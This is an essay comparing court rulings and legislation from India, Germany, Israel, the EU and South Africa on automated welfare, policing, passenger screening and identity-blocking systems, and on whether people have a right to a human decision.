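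The majority in Delhi weighed 99.76% against 0.232% and decided in favour of the larger number. The German court in the hijacking case refused to make such a comparison. German judges might still have upheld the ration rule, because they would probably have relied on the right to a subsistence minimum, which they do weigh against other interests. They would more likely have differed from the Delhi majority in how they treated the evidence. In the benefit sanctions case, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to rely on the government's assumptions, whereas Sikri set aside the disputed studies and trusted the government to fix the failures.

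A right to dignity can still be useful when judges may balance it against other interests. Chandrachud also applied proportionality, but he reached the opposite result because he gave more weight to the failure rates and less to official promises. When the right is not absolute, the most important question may be who has to prove how often the machine fails.

### Bulk cancellations and the death of Santoshi Kumari

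Many families lost their rations before any fingerprint check because officials had removed their cards from the database. In September 2017, a year before the judgment, 11-year-old Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her family had stopped receiving grain because their ration card was not linked to an Aadhaar number, according to Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018). Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

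The reported problem in her case was a missing link between two records, not a failed fingerprint match. Campaigners often present her death as the work of a machine, and Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, writes that a biometric system flagged a mismatch and that nobody applied their mind to her case. The claim that nobody considered her case is fair, but a clerk with a printed list of unlinked cards could have cancelled them just as thoughtlessly. The family needed someone to visit them, or at least write to them, before the grain stopped.

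On 24 October 2017, less than a month after she died, the Aadhaar authority issued a circular on exceptions for people whose authentication fails. Sikri relied on it when he wrote that the government had dealt with the problem. The column that Chinmaya IAS reposted found little evidence that shops followed the circular, and counted at least 25 hunger deaths since 2017 that it traced to disrupted rations or pensions. The cause of any one of these deaths is hard to prove, because people who starve are usually also ill. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* criticises the system for treating every failure as the user's mistake, which leaves the hungriest people to prove that they did nothing wrong.

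### Telangana's eligibility software

Since 2016, the southern state of Telangana has not only checked people's identity but also used a program called Samagra Vedika to assess whether they are eligible for welfare. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains that the program relies on "entity resolution", in which machine-learning software matches records in different databases that seem to belong to the same person. If the software matches a man's ration card to a car registration, the program can mark his household as too rich for subsidised food.

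The program can confuse people with similar names. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center describes a widow named Bee, whose late husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. The program wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and officials accepted the result. They could reject the result only if they supplied reasons and evidence, but they needed neither to accept it. Although the program was formally there to support officials' decisions, this rule gave an official in a hurry a strong incentive to accept the match and leave Bee without food.

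Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. It is not clear how many of these decisions were wrong. The government at first said that all the cancelled cards were fraudulent, and outsiders have not been able to measure the program's error rate. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but could not get access to it.

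S. Q. Masood, an activist who has also challenged the Telangana police's use of facial recognition, sued over the cancellations. The state's High Court dismissed his case in a few lines because the Covid lockdown had ended. He appealed, and his lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, argued that cancelling cards by algorithm violated the 2017 privacy ruling, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field and deal quickly with cardholders' complaints. After hearing that the state considered 17 factors before cancelling a card, they told it that it should have been more cautious.

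This order is one of the strongest in any of the welfare cases in practical terms, since it sent people to examine about 1.9 million decisions. It is much weaker as a precedent, because the Supreme Court of India described the complaint as one about cancellation without a hearing and granted a remedy without ruling that the use of an algorithm violated privacy or dignity.

It also did not resolve the problem in practice. Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court, which said in November 2023 that two of them were eligible for rations. The two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Two months later, the state was using the same software on new applications, South First reported in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). South First's *Rights organisations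 want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan* reports that campaign groups are still asking the state to carry out the field checks and to guarantee human review in any future system.

### Identity checks that require a blink

The Supreme Court of India gave a clearer answer about automated identity checks in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (2025). Indian banks and phone companies must verify who their customers are, and many use an app that asks customers to blink at the camera to show that they are live people and not photographs. Some acid attack survivors cannot blink, and blind people may be unable to line up their faces with the frame on the screen. Acid attack survivors brought one of the two petitions, and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought the other.

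On 30 April 2025 two judges ruled in their favour and held that Article 21 includes a right to accessible digital services. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) explains that companies and regulators had designed the checks without considering disabled users. The court issued twenty directions. Regulators must allow other ways of showing that a customer is alive and present, a requirement highlighted in the University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy*. They must also keep a paper procedure available. The judges also ordered human review of rejected applications, in which officials can override an automated refusal if an accessibility problem caused it.

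That direction is the closest India's Supreme Court has come to ordering a right to a human decision, but it covers only people shut out by the design of an identity check. The court did not object to automation itself, and a customer who can blink may still open an account without speaking to anyone. The same reasoning would apply well to ration shops, because a labourer with worn fingertips and an acid attack survivor both face a check that requires something their bodies cannot provide. So far, people like the labourer have a promise that the court recorded in 2018, while the 2025 direction gives people like the survivor access to an official who can approve them.

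### The proposed right to a human decision

No Indian court is reported to have ruled in 2026 on whether the state may use AI to make decisions about people. In June, the Supreme Court published draft rules that would bar AI from deciding cases, bail or sentences. The draft concerns the courts' own work and places no binding limits on decisions about ration cards, but Sahdev (2026), in *Supreme Court AI rules*, treats it as a ruling that protects judges and leaves everyone else subject to decisions by machines. When a petitioner asked the court to protect people's thoughts and decisions from algorithmic manipulation, the judges called the issue important but left it to the government, according to Roy, in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*.

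The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not fill the gap, since it has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, as Chaudhary points out. Section 8 does require whoever holds personal data to keep it accurate and complete if they are likely to use it for a decision that affects the person. Bee could argue that Telangana breached such a duty by recording another man's car as her husband's. But the act's rights to see and correct data cover data that people have agreed to share, so they may not help people whose data the state merges without their consent. The rest of India's AI policy consists of non-binding guidelines and an ethics bill that parliament has not passed, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026).

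Chaudhary, who teaches law in Delhi, proposes a constitutional right to human decision-making, based on Articles 14 (equality) and 21. It would apply wherever automated systems materially affect life, liberty, livelihood or dignity. A human would have to review each case before the state withdrew a benefit or imposed a penalty, and the state would have to explain in plain terms what kinds of factors the system used. People could contest the result before it took effect. Independent experts would audit the most important systems and publish their findings.

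This is a proposal that Chaudhary thinks courts or parliament should adopt. He derives it from the requirement that officials apply their minds and give reasons, which Indian courts have enforced since before *Maneka Gandhi*. Other writers start from the same cases but make slightly different demands. Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that judges should require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and tied to a responsible human, and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Algorithmic Citizenship* calls for "algorithmic due process". An agency could meet most of these demands without having a person decide every case.

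Chaudhary's right to contest a decision in advance would probably have helped Bee more than his requirement of human review. Officials in Telangana did look at the program's results, and they accepted them. A letter saying "our records show that your husband owns a car" would have let her answer before she lost her rations. Neither safeguard works very well in the ration shop, because a family cannot wait for an official or an appeal while the dealer closes for the day. A default rule that the shop hands over the month's grain when the reader fails, and the state investigates afterwards, would serve families better, since a mistake about an impostor would lose the state a few kilos of rice.

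## Police data analysis in Germany, with rulings from Israel and India

People whose records the German police run through an analysis program usually never find out, unlike a family refused by the machine at an Indian ration shop, so they have little chance to complain about mistakes. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found in *Automated data analysis* (2023) (1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20) that the laws on such programs in the states of Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. It relied on a right that comes partly from the dignity clause but that parliament may limit. The court did not object in principle to the police using this software, and much of the judgment explains how lawmakers could make its use acceptable.

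### What the Hesse platform combines

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Hesse's police kept their records in several systems that did not work together. The government illustrated the danger of this with the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders across Germany while information did not reach the officers who needed it.

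The platform automatically copied three databases: law enforcement records, data kept for future investigations, and the case management system, in which officers record almost everything they do. Depending on the case, it also drew on phone connection data, the contents of seized phones, and messages between police stations. Officers could add material from social networks if a court allowed it, but the platform had no direct connection to the internet.

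Suppose a detective enters the phone number of a man suspected of planning an attack. The platform might show that the number is stored in a phone the police seized two years earlier in another town, and that its owner was a passenger in a car mentioned in an accident report. An officer could have found the same link by hand, perhaps after weeks of work. The statute also allowed the police to analyse the data statistically and to have the program filter out information that seemed unimportant.

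At the hearing in December 2022, Hesse said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. They used it in 2,000 of these cases to avert a danger and in the other 12,000 to take precautions against serious crimes before a specific danger had arisen. The complaints were admissible only against the second use, so the ruling concerned six in seven cases.

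The case management system holds data on many people who have done nothing wrong, such as witnesses, accident victims and people who filed a complaint. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in it was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had documented something about each of them. Queries to mobile phone masts, which show whose phones were in an area, added data on many more people. The federal data protection officer said each query produced around 100,000 pieces of data.

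### A right that comes from dignity and can be limited

The right to informational self-determination lets people decide, in principle, who may use data about them and for what purpose. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it in its 1983 census judgment as part of the personality right, which rests on both personal freedom and dignity. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stop exercising other freedoms, for example by staying away from a demonstration. But it held that people must accept limits on the right that serve an overriding public interest and are based on a statute.

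In 2023 the judges therefore applied the ordinary proportionality test. They accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, that the software helped achieve it, and that no milder method worked equally well. The laws failed because they allowed serious intrusions on grounds too slight to justify them. The judges did not apply Article 1(1) by itself or find that the software treats people as objects.

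The court warned in 2023 that the laws let the police create "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click". In the 1969 microcensus decision, it had ruled that the state may not catalogue a person's entire personality. In 2023, however, it treated profiling as a reason for stricter conditions, which the police can meet if the danger is grave enough. A lawyer could still argue that a sufficiently complete profile violates dignity whatever the danger, but the court did not say in this judgment how complete the profile would have to be.

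Under an existing German rule, police may use data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose by similar means. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers is subject to even tighter limits. The court thought the existing rule might not be enough by itself, because it dates from a time when people did most of the linking and could link only a limited number of records. A program that removes this limit can reveal things about someone that none of the original records contained.

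### How the court graded the intrusion

How serious the intrusion is depends mainly on which data the program may use and what it may do with them. Lawmakers can reduce the intrusion by excluding biometric data or people who are not suspects, by setting short storage periods, or by requiring officers to add files manually for each analysis. Restricting access to a few trained officers also helps, because they will probably run fewer searches.

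The mildest method is a simple comparison, in which an officer enters a name and the program finds matching entries. An open search is much more intrusive, because the program looks for statistical peculiarities without starting from a known case. German police tried a method between these two after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In North Rhine-Westphalia, they gathered data on about 5.2 million people and filtered it for young Muslim men with a student background, looking for people who might be waiting to carry out an attack. The search produced roughly 11,000 matches but apparently identified no terrorists. In 2006 the court held that a general threat of terrorism did not justify such a search.

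The intrusion is also smaller if a person has to prompt the program again after every few matching steps. This is one of the few points in the 2023 judgment where human involvement makes a legal difference. The court valued this requirement because it limits how much the program can link, and did not suggest that people have a right to an officer's judgement.

| What the law lets the program do | What must justify its use |
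|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for instance by producing precise profiles or making it likelier that the police investigate uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Intrude less seriously, because the law restricts the data and the methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or the protection of something especially important without such a danger |
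| Find no more than officers could find slowly by hand, or identify only dangerous places | Compliance with the rules on reusing data may be enough |

Establishing an identifiable danger requires specific facts, and general experience is not enough. The facts must show at least what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are probably involved.

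Suppose thieves blow up a cash machine near a motorway. The Hesse police had designated certain types of crime after which they always expected further offences. If this crime were one of those types, they would have assumed that another attack was coming and run the analysis. The court wanted facts about the particular thieves, for example that they had rented a second car and photographed another bank. It also objected that the police treated every record on the platform as suitable for every case.

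The Hesse and Hamburg laws restricted neither the data nor the methods, so they needed the strictest threshold, which neither contained. Both states replied that their police did not do everything the laws allowed and that the technology did not yet make it possible. Hamburg had never used its law. The Federal Constitutional Court judged the laws by what they permitted, which is sensible because the manufacturer can update the software overnight. It declared the Hamburg provision void and let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under tighter conditions, including a written explanation for each case.

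### Self-learning systems and scores for dangerousness

The laws' wording would also have allowed self-learning systems and programs that assess how dangerous a person is. The judges considered both especially intrusive. They cited an EU ruling on passenger screening to explain that a self-learning system can alter the profiles it searches for, or create new ones, until nobody can work out why it picked someone. They added that when the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might manipulate it or read the data unnoticed.

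The German court allowed the police to use self-learning systems to analyse data when there is an identifiable danger, but only with special procedural safeguards. It did not specify these safeguards because the complainants had not properly raised the issue. A statute that lets the police analyse data before there is such a danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The court also noted that a fixed program can be too complex for its users to check.

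A man whom a model scores as highly dangerous, like the mother flagged for neglect, may be unable to refute the forecast or change the facts behind it. The requirement of an identifiable danger helps him because the police need facts that connect him with a foreseeable incident, and resembling earlier offenders is not enough. The court in effect required individual assessment, but it did not say that only a human could carry it out.

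### New laws and new complaints

The ruling encouraged lawmakers more than it restrained them. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of new state and federal laws. He counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on security authorities' use of information in which the court also demanded changes to a measure without rejecting it altogether. The judgment's detailed instructions can easily be read as a guide to drafting legislation, but in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the court's suggestions for limiting the data.

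Hesse amended its law in 2023. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that had organised the first complaints, filed another in June 2024. Its *Information and resources on automated data analysis* says the new version leaves essential rules to the police. In July 2025 the group challenged Bavaria's law on VeRA, a platform also based on Gotham, which it says the Bavarian police had used for at least a year without any legal basis. Both complaints were still pending in autumn 2026.

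A third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, ended without a judgment on the merits. The state made extensive changes to its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte learned that the court would not hear the case. The state's police may continue to use Gotham, but the court's refusal does not mean it approved the new law.

In May 2026, the federal government sent parliament a bill for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police (Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026)). Section 9b of the bill would let the Criminal Police Office merge and analyse the data it can access if someone is suspected of having committed a serious crime, or if facts indicate that a person will commit such a crime, for example against life or liberty, within a foreseeable time. The second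 condition follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger almost word for word.

The bill is more permissive about data. It forbids a direct connection to the internet or to non-police registers, but officers may query other state registers, even automatically, and add the results to the analysis. They may also direct an analysis at certain people who are not suspects, such as possible witnesses, unless those people's interests outweigh the need for it. Another provision allows the office to train self-learning systems on personal data.

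Experts at a parliamentary hearing on 21 September took positions ranging from approval to outright rejection (Bundestag, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, 2026). A month later, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. A companion bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would amend the Code of Criminal Procedure to allow analysis across separate criminal cases.

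Two other federal reforms have gone further through parliament. On 25 September 2026 a majority of all members backed new powers for the Federal Police after a botched vote in July, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The responsible committee had added automated detection of dangers and real-time biometric detection to that bill. In November parliament passed new AI powers for the intelligence services. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, object that lawmakers used a sense of urgency to escape established requirements. They are also puzzled that the domestic and foreign services face different controls, since in their view the domestic service needs the stronger ones.

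### Why the police want the tools

Investigators have more material than they can read. A single seized phone may hold tens of thousands of messages, and a gang that divides its work between several countries leaves traces in files that no single officer sees together. The detectives' union BDK welcomed the federal plans for this reason in *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (2026), arguing that serious crime increasingly escapes traditional investigation. The federal government (Bundesregierung) adds that officers dealing with a possible attack need results as quickly as possible.

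These arguments are fairly strong, and the constitutional court accepted most of them. The police had lawfully collected the data, and people may die if they overlook a link. The court also observed that the program checks most people within seconds and that nothing further happens to those without a match. Possibly only a few of the 14,000 yearly cases in Hesse involved anything like a score for dangerousness. But the court's acceptance of the aim does not show how often the platform prevents crimes, and the number of searches is a poor measure of that.

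### The critics on discrimination and human control

Critics fear that the software will repeat the bias in police records. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1% carry illegal drugs. The police search 1,000 people in the first district, finding drugs on ten, and 200 in the second, finding drugs on two. Their files now contain five times as many offenders from the first district, although its residents offend no more often. The files also contain 990 innocent people from the first district and 198 from the second. A program that looks for people with many links to known offenders will send the police back to the first district.

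The Federal Constitutional Court took this risk seriously, though it also thought automation could prevent discrimination. A program that ignores names and skin colour might treat people more fairly than an officer acting on a hunch. The closer the effects come to the discrimination that Article 3(3) of the Basic Law forbids, such as disadvantages based on origin or religion, the harder the risks are to accept. The federal bill obliges the Criminal Police Office to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use, but section 9b does not prescribe a test for finding them.

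The same section bans decisions that rest solely on the automated analysis and have a direct adverse legal effect on someone or affect them significantly. This is close to a statutory right to a human decision. The ban may change little in practice, because an analysis platform has its main effect earlier, when it determines whom the police notice. If a program lists 40 people and an officer puts the first five under observation, a human has formally made each decision. Trapp (2026) raises this problem in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* when she asks what changes once software helps determine what the state sees. Rohrbach (2026) finds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the federal bills leave questions of human control, discrimination and legal protection unanswered.

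Some critics want a judge involved before police search the data. Under the police bill, the head of the Criminal Police Office or a legally qualified official there orders the analysis. WisteV (2026), an association of white-collar crime lawyers, pointed out that the draft for criminal proceedings did not specify who had to order it, and called for a judge's approval. A judge who sees only the police's account may approve most requests, but the police would at least have to write down why they need these data for this case.

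The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte also calls the algorithms a black box. That criticism is convincing for a trained model that ranks suspects, but less so for a diagram of links whose underlying records an officer can open and check. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that permanently pooling the records of suspects, victims and witnesses is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no limits on storage. The 2023 judgment supports his first point, since the court treated joining separate data as an interference. But the court required a maximum storage period only for large collections of phone connection data, so his conclusion goes further than the ruling.

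### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The EU has banned one use that the German court subjected to strict conditions. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done, and never only on features such as their nationality, debts, number of children or type of car.

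A program that scored a man as a likely burglar because he was 22, in debt and living in a certain street would be illegal. The police may use AI to support a human's assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban therefore does not cover a search that starts from a suspect's fingerprint on a window. It also does not cover most forecasts of where burglaries will happen. The German court likewise treated the search for dangerous places as less intrusive.

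The word "solely" narrows the ban, as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR. A police force could argue that it also considered a recent arrest, and a court would then have to decide whether the arrest affected the score. Tools outside the ban are still regulated, because police analysis software usually counts as high-risk under the Act, as *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026) notes. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so it offers little protection against the new powers of the German intelligence services.

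### Phone tracking and number plates in Israel

Israel's Supreme Court considered a system used to order people to stay at home. In March 2020 the government let the General Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, trace the contacts of people with Covid. The health ministry sent the agency each patient's details, the agency used mobile phone data to find who had been nearby, and the ministry texted those people to tell them to quarantine. For the recipients, this was very close to a solely automated decision. Location data could not reliably show whether a wall had separated two phones, and in the summer of 2020 the ministry released thousands of people from quarantine after they appealed.

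In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (April 2020), the court accepted the tracking as a short-term emergency measure but held that the government could not continue it without legislation. It was particularly troubled that a secret service was monitoring citizens who wished the state no harm. Because journalists have sources to protect, the court required either their consent or an opportunity for them to go to court. The Knesset passed a law that July.

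The court reviewed the tracking again in March 2021. It left the law in place but restricted its use to patients who did not cooperate when the health ministry's investigators asked about their contacts. By then the ministry had far more investigators, and vaccinations had begun to reduce the danger. The investigators mattered to the question of necessity because they could get the information less intrusively. Both rulings rested on the right to privacy, which has its own section in the Basic Law on Human Dignity and Liberty, and neither established a right to have a person make the quarantine decision.

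The question of legislation arose again with Hawk-Eye, a police camera network that reads number plates and stores where and when each car passed. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel petitioned the Supreme Court in 2021, arguing that the police had run the system for years without authority from parliament. The state cited the general duties of the police as the legal basis. In 2024 the Knesset amended the Police Ordinance to regulate such cameras, which shifted the dispute from whether the police may keep the database to how long they may store the data and who may search it. The database still includes drivers with no criminal record, much as police data in Hesse can include a witness to an accident.

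### Facial recognition in Telangana

The Indian case began in May 2021, when police in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, stopped S. Q. Masood, the activist who also sued over the cancelled ration cards. They told him to take off his Covid mask and photographed him although he objected. The state's police use facial recognition software to compare such pictures with their records of suspects and missing people. Masood asked the police why they had taken the photograph and what would happen to it. When he got no answer, he went to the state's High Court with the support of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group.

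In 2017, India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy that the state may limit only through a proportionate law. The petitioner argues that the system violates this right because no statute authorises it and it is disproportionate. In January 2022, the High Court asked the state to respond, and no judgment has been reported since.

Masood's best argument is the absence of a statute. Hesse at least had a law that the constitutional court could review and parliament could amend. If Telangana's police have no legal basis for comparing faces, the state should lose at the first step of the 2017 test, however accurate the software is.

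## Passenger screening, blocked identity numbers and immigration control

Unlike the police in Telangana, the European authorities that screen air passengers act under a detailed law. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger name records, which hold the details of each booking, to a passenger information unit in the member state where the flight lands or takes off. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law in the Belgian constitutional court, which referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), decided on 21 June, the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by reading strict limits into it.

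### How the screening works

A passenger's record includes travel dates, the route, baggage, contact and payment details, and the other people on the booking. Each item reveals little on its own, but the judges noted that together they can show a person's habits, relationships and finances, and even diet or health. Software checks every record before the flight arrives or departs, whether or not anyone suspects the passenger.

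The screening first compares the passenger's record with databases. The directive refers vaguely to "relevant" databases, and the court narrowed this to lists of people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have under an alert. Otherwise the authorities could have used a plane ticket as a reason to search intelligence files and build a detailed profile of whoever bought it. A man who has the same name and date of birth as a fugitive might produce a match at this stage.

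The software may also compare the record with criteria that staff have set in advance, based on how certain criminals travel. For instance, a criterion might pick out people who book a one-way ticket a few hours before departure, pay with someone else's card and take an unusually indirect route. Such a criterion can flag a passenger who has never been in a police file. The court required the criteria to take account of facts that suggest innocence as well as guilt. Criteria must not rely on race, religion, political opinions or health, and a neutral criterion must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of such characteristics.

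The court also ruled that member states may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat. After six months they must delete the records of passengers who have given no objective grounds for concern, although the directive allowed storage for five years.

### Five wrong matches for every correct one

The European Commission had reported that when staff checked the matches by hand in 2018 and 2019, they found at least five out of six people had been matched wrongly.

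Almost any search for a very small group in a large population produces such a ratio, even when the software is right about nearly everyone. Suppose that a million passengers include 100 whom the police should examine, and that the program finds all of them. If it also flags 500 of the other 999,900, five out of six matches are wrong, yet it has wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of ordinary passengers.

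The Commission's figure also makes the software look more accurate, because a match counted as correct if the person who checked it thought the authorities should look further, whether or not the passenger had done anything wrong.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that false matches limit the system's usefulness. It found that they did not make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. The court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows. If reviewers catch 490 of the 500 false matches, the police receive 110 names, ten of them wrong. If reviewers catch only half, the police receive 350 names, 250 of them wrong.

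According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, the court never said how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. It evidently accepted a rate of five false matches out of six, at least when a person checks each match.

### Why the court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the court interpreted as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Since this exclusion rests on the directive's wording, EU lawmakers could try to remove it by amending the directive.

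But the court also gave reasons that an amendment would not remove so easily. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer has little to check. The passenger may also be unable to challenge the result in court, particularly on the ground that it was discriminatory, even though Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy.

A model trained on old cases and then frozen falls outside the court's description, and it also seems to pass the French Constitutional Council's similar test. The opacity objection still applies if staff cannot explain the model's matches. A short list of criteria would probably be acceptable if analysts found the criteria with a model's help, understood them and approved them.

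### What the human reviewer must do

The directive already required someone to review each match individually, and the court spelled out what the review involves. Reviewers may pass a name to the police or another competent authority only if they find grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. They must also hold back results that seem discriminatory. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the unit must document each review.

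If the reviewer and the software reach different conclusions, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. They may not base a decision that significantly harms someone solely on the automated result.

Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to reveal the criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security.

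These instructions on human review are among the most precise that any court in this field has given. Their weakest part is the duty to spot discrimination, because people who review one file at a time tend to miss it, as loan officers do. The court also gave data protection officers access to the criteria and databases, and they are much better placed to find discrimination.

The judges relied on the Charter rights to private life (Article 7), data protection (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 21) and an effective remedy (Article 47). They called the interference with private life and data protection "undeniably serious", but repeated that these rights are not absolute and tested whether the system was proportionate. The court based the duty of human review on the directive and the high rate of false matches, not on Article 1, which protects dignity. It did not say that passengers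 have a right to human judgement for its own sake. More accurate software would weaken the main argument for the review, though the directive would still require it.

### How a suspicion became a block in South Africa

In the EU, a person has to check a match before the authorities act on it. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs acted before checking. It keeps the national population register, in which every citizen and permanent resident has an identity number, and it placed a marker against numbers that looked suspicious, for example because two people might share one or because the holder appeared to be an illegal immigrant. A marker for suspected illegal immigration automatically blocked the number, and until recently nobody told the holder.

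Banks, the grants agency and many other bodies check people against this register. A person whose number was blocked could not get a passport, vote or open a bank account, and could lose access to health care and education. The department's lawyer told the court that it was impossible to change the system so that officials could mark a number first and block it later.

The Pretoria High Court case began with a woman from Eswatini, then called Swaziland, who had been a permanent resident since 1998. In 2012 her bank warned her that someone was impersonating her, and she reported it to the department. Officials found a second identity number under her name and opened an investigation. In 2018 they told her that she had probably obtained her own papers unlawfully and would very likely be deported. By September 2019 the department had blocked her number. It insisted that her fingerprints matched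 both applications, but it never charged her with a crime. It lifted the block less than three months before the hearing, after she had spent eleven years in uncertainty.

This system combined the faults of human and automated decisions. An official could raise the suspicion, but no official had to consider whether it justified shutting someone out of ordinary life. The software shut the person out automatically because its designers had not provided a way to record a suspicion without doing so.

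### What the Pretoria court held

Lawyers for Human Rights, which had 134 similar files, and the legal services company LegalWise joined the woman's case. Judge van der Schyff of the North Gauteng High Court ruled in *P.P.M and Others v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (2024) on 16 January 2024. By then the department had conceded that it may not block identity numbers without a fair procedure. It had recently unblocked about 1.8 million, but some 702,000 remained blocked.

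The judge accepted that the department may mark a number in order to investigate it. She also read its statutory power to "seize" an incorrect identity card as covering a block, since taking the card has little effect when everyone checks a database. But officials may block a number only after they have followed a fair procedure and reached a final decision on the person's status. To block it while they are still investigating, they need a court order.

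She compared this with arrest, which is lawful only because a statute permits it under certain conditions. No statute permitted the department to block a number on mere suspicion, so its practice violated the right to just administrative action under section 33 of the constitution.

The woman had also relied on dignity under section 10, along with her rights to security of the person, citizenship and free movement. The judge held that, because of the department's concession, she did not need to decide which of these rights the department had infringed. She quoted Lawyers for Human Rights, which said that people became "ghosts in the system" and lived "lives of indignity and inequality". On her own initiative, she added that the department had ignored *ubuntu*, an African idea of shared humanity that South African courts associate with fairness, compassion and dignity. Dignity influenced her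 view of the case, but a lawyer cannot cite the judgment as a finding that an automated block violates section 10.

She also did not require a human to make the decision. A program that warned people, took their answers into account and gave written reasons might satisfy much of her order, provided that the final decision on their status complied with immigration and citizenship law. But the department could not use the design of its own software as an excuse. If the law allows a marker but not an immediate block, the state has to buy or build a system that can apply the marker without the block.

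### The numbers that are still blocked

The judge suspended her declaration for twelve months because the department said that lifting every block at once would endanger security. She ordered the department to unblock children's identity numbers immediately unless it had made a final decision to withdraw their parents' status. She also gave it 90 days to deal with the two organisations' listed clients, but it missed the deadline. On 18 September 2024, in the North Gauteng High Court case *Lawyers for Human Rights v Minister of Home Affairs and Another*, she ordered the department to unblock those clients' numbers at once but did not find it in contempt of court.

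The department then struggled to find the people it had blocked. Many of the letters it sent went to useless addresses. It also published a notice in the official gazette giving people 30 days to respond, and received 3,054 emails in reply, fewer than one for every 200 blocked numbers. In March 2025, when 687,323 numbers were still blocked, the North Gauteng High Court extended the suspension to 28 March 2027 in *Minister of Home Affairs and Another v Lawyers for Human Rights* (2025). The judge thought the department's explanation sufficient, but found its silence about new legislation "glaring".

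The department said in SAnews' *Home Affairs launches campaign to resolve blocked ID numbers* (2026) that it had unblocked 2,202,368 identity numbers by June 2026. More than 300,000 remained blocked, according to eNCA's *Over 300k SA IDs remain blocked, deadline looms to verify identities* (2026), so the department has reversed almost nine in ten of the blocks. It lifted some only to restart the procedure properly, so the reversals do not prove that every suspicion was wrong. But in EWN's *Home Affairs DDG promises action on 300 000 remaining blocked IDs*, the department traced the problem to mistakes in its own register going back to 2005.

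The department told the remaining people to come to an office by 10 July 2026 and warned that it might otherwise cancel their numbers. This is risky because people who never heard about the block cannot respond to a notice about it. The department could reach some of them more reliably when they try to use their numbers, for instance by having bank clerks give them a letter explaining what to do.

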